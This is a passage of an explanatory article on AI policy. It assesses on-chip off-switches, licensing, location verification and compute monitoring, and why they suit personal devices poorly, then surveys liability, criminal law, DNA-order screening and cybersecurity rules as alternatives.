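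| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several parties sign cryptographically |

One proposal for an off-switch would scatter thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block controls circuitry that the chip needs and holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. A cryptographically signed licence renews the allowance. If the allowance runs out before a new licence arrives, the block stops the circuitry it controls, which makes the chip useless.

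Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks the estimate for each block is probably too low, because protection against tampering takes extra circuitry.

A different design seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor monitors the data going in and out, counts operations, and can produce records that an inspector could check. Opening the enclosure erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip. Protection concentrated in one place is easier to strengthen, but nobody has established how much the monitoring would slow the chip.

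Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed to verify an international treaty are the least mature. Countries that do not trust each other would want mechanisms that count operations on the chip, check how a model was trained and stop violations, but all three need more research. The tools available now mostly help a government regulate companies within its own borders.

The survey cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If work had started in April 2026, when the survey appeared, the mechanisms would be in place between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated over a similar period, which would leave governments with less power to require them.

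One researcher based the ratings on their own reading of the literature and chose the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The ratings mainly concern data-centre chips, and a mechanism that is ready for a data centre may be unsuitable for a laptop.

### Why these mechanisms suit personal machines badly

Running a licensing system for hundreds of millions of devices would probably be harder than adding the extra circuitry. Even 10,000 security blocks would take up only 1.4% of the transistors in an Apple M4, whereas the licensing system would have to handle many devices that spend weeks switched off or offline. If 100 million PCs renewed their licences every month and one renewal in 100,000 failed by mistake, about 12,000 PCs a year would stop working properly. Most households, unlike data centres, have no engineers to deal with such failures.

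Checking a chip's location also raises a bigger privacy problem for laptops and phones than for data centres, because it reveals where a person is rather than where a building is. One way to do it is to time the chip's replies to servers in known places, since no signal can travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that this would cost less than $1 million over several years, including setup.

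Monitoring software could also wrongly flag many innocent people. Researchers have built classifiers that recognised AI training in cloud data centres with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power use and network traffic. If a similar system wrongly flagged 1% of 100 million PCs, a million owners would come under suspicion. It would also have to detect harmful inference rather than training, and distinguish it from the neural networks that ordinary PCs run all day for captions and video calls.

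Remote off-switches would create a security risk, because criminals or a hostile government that gained control of the licensing system could disable millions of computers at once, including those in hospitals and ministries. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disablement because it would give chip-producing countries too much power. Importing countries would have even more reason to object if it covered their officials' laptops.

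Ansari argues that protection against tampering only has to make cheating cost more than complying and leave evidence that inspectors can find later, as in international nuclear inspections. This could work for a large cluster, because the owner would have to tamper with thousands of chips and could expect an inspection. But someone running a small model at home needs only one machine, which inspectors are unlikely to examine.

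Some mechanisms would barely affect a laptop even if they worked perfectly. In one licensing scheme, a GPU without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal computing performance. If the same limit applied to the arithmetic of the example laptop's NPU, the laptop could still generate 31 tokens a second, compared with the 34 that memory bandwidth normally allows. Reading a 1,000-token prompt would take 32 seconds instead of a third of a second, which would annoy users but not prevent misuse.

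New mechanisms would also not affect the PCs and phones that people already own. If a lock covered only the NPU, the CPU and GPU could still run the same model. Extending the lock to all three would mean licensing nearly everything a computer does. Ansari reports a similar objection from a critic of the whole approach, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that controlling it would require controlling all distributed computing.

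### Rules on conduct

Laws about what people do with AI apply equally whether a model runs on an NPU, a gaming card or a rented server. They also do not require monitoring everyone's devices, although they mostly take effect after the harm has occurred.

Liability makes companies pay for harm their products cause. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files if a defect caused the harm. In complex cases, a court can presume that a product was defective, so the victim does not have to explain how the software works.

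The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model would usually be exempt, but a company that builds the same model into a product it sells would not. Courts may have to decide how this applies to a company that gives weights away to promote its paid services. Liability is also less useful when someone misuses a model deliberately, because the model may have no defect and the person responsible may be unable to pay damages.

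Criminal law can punish that person directly. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or up to three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, websites that host such images have also had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The police still have to identify the offender, which can be difficult if the offender made the image with a local model and nobody else has a record of it. Penalties are also unlikely to deter people who do not expect to be caught or do not care if they are.

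Some harmful uses of AI require physical goods as well as information. A model may be able to suggest a harmful genetic sequence, but most people would have to order the DNA from a company. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would require suppliers of certain biological products, such as synthetic DNA of concern, to check that their customers have a legitimate need for them. Such checks work regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. They need broad international coverage, because buyers could otherwise turn to suppliers in countries without such rules. They do not address cyberattacks or propaganda, which require no special goods.

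### Preparing before an ability spreads

The diffusion rule was partly meant to give the Bureau of Industry and Security time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before the newest weights and largest clusters spread around the world. The bureau limited the computing power of one class of approved foreign data centre operators so that their clusters would stay about 12 months behind those needed for the most advanced models.

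Governments can still use that approach without the rule, because models that fit on a personal computer already trail the most capable models by roughly a year. If a new data-centre model is much better at finding software flaws, its developer could give early access to the people who maintain important programs, so that they can find and fix flaws before a laptop model has the same ability. Users would then need to install the fixes in time.

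The EU's Cyber Resilience Act was not written for AI in particular, but it shortens the time that a known flaw remains useful to attackers, including those using local models. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of connected products, from laptops to home routers, have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of them. From December 2027, manufacturers must also provide security updates for new products, normally for at least five years.

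A year is not always long enough. Hospitals and factories often keep equipment that no longer receives updates, and developing a vaccine or replacing an insecure industrial system can take much longer. Defenders also lose some of that time if nobody tests the newest models for the relevant ability, or if the developer does not share the results.
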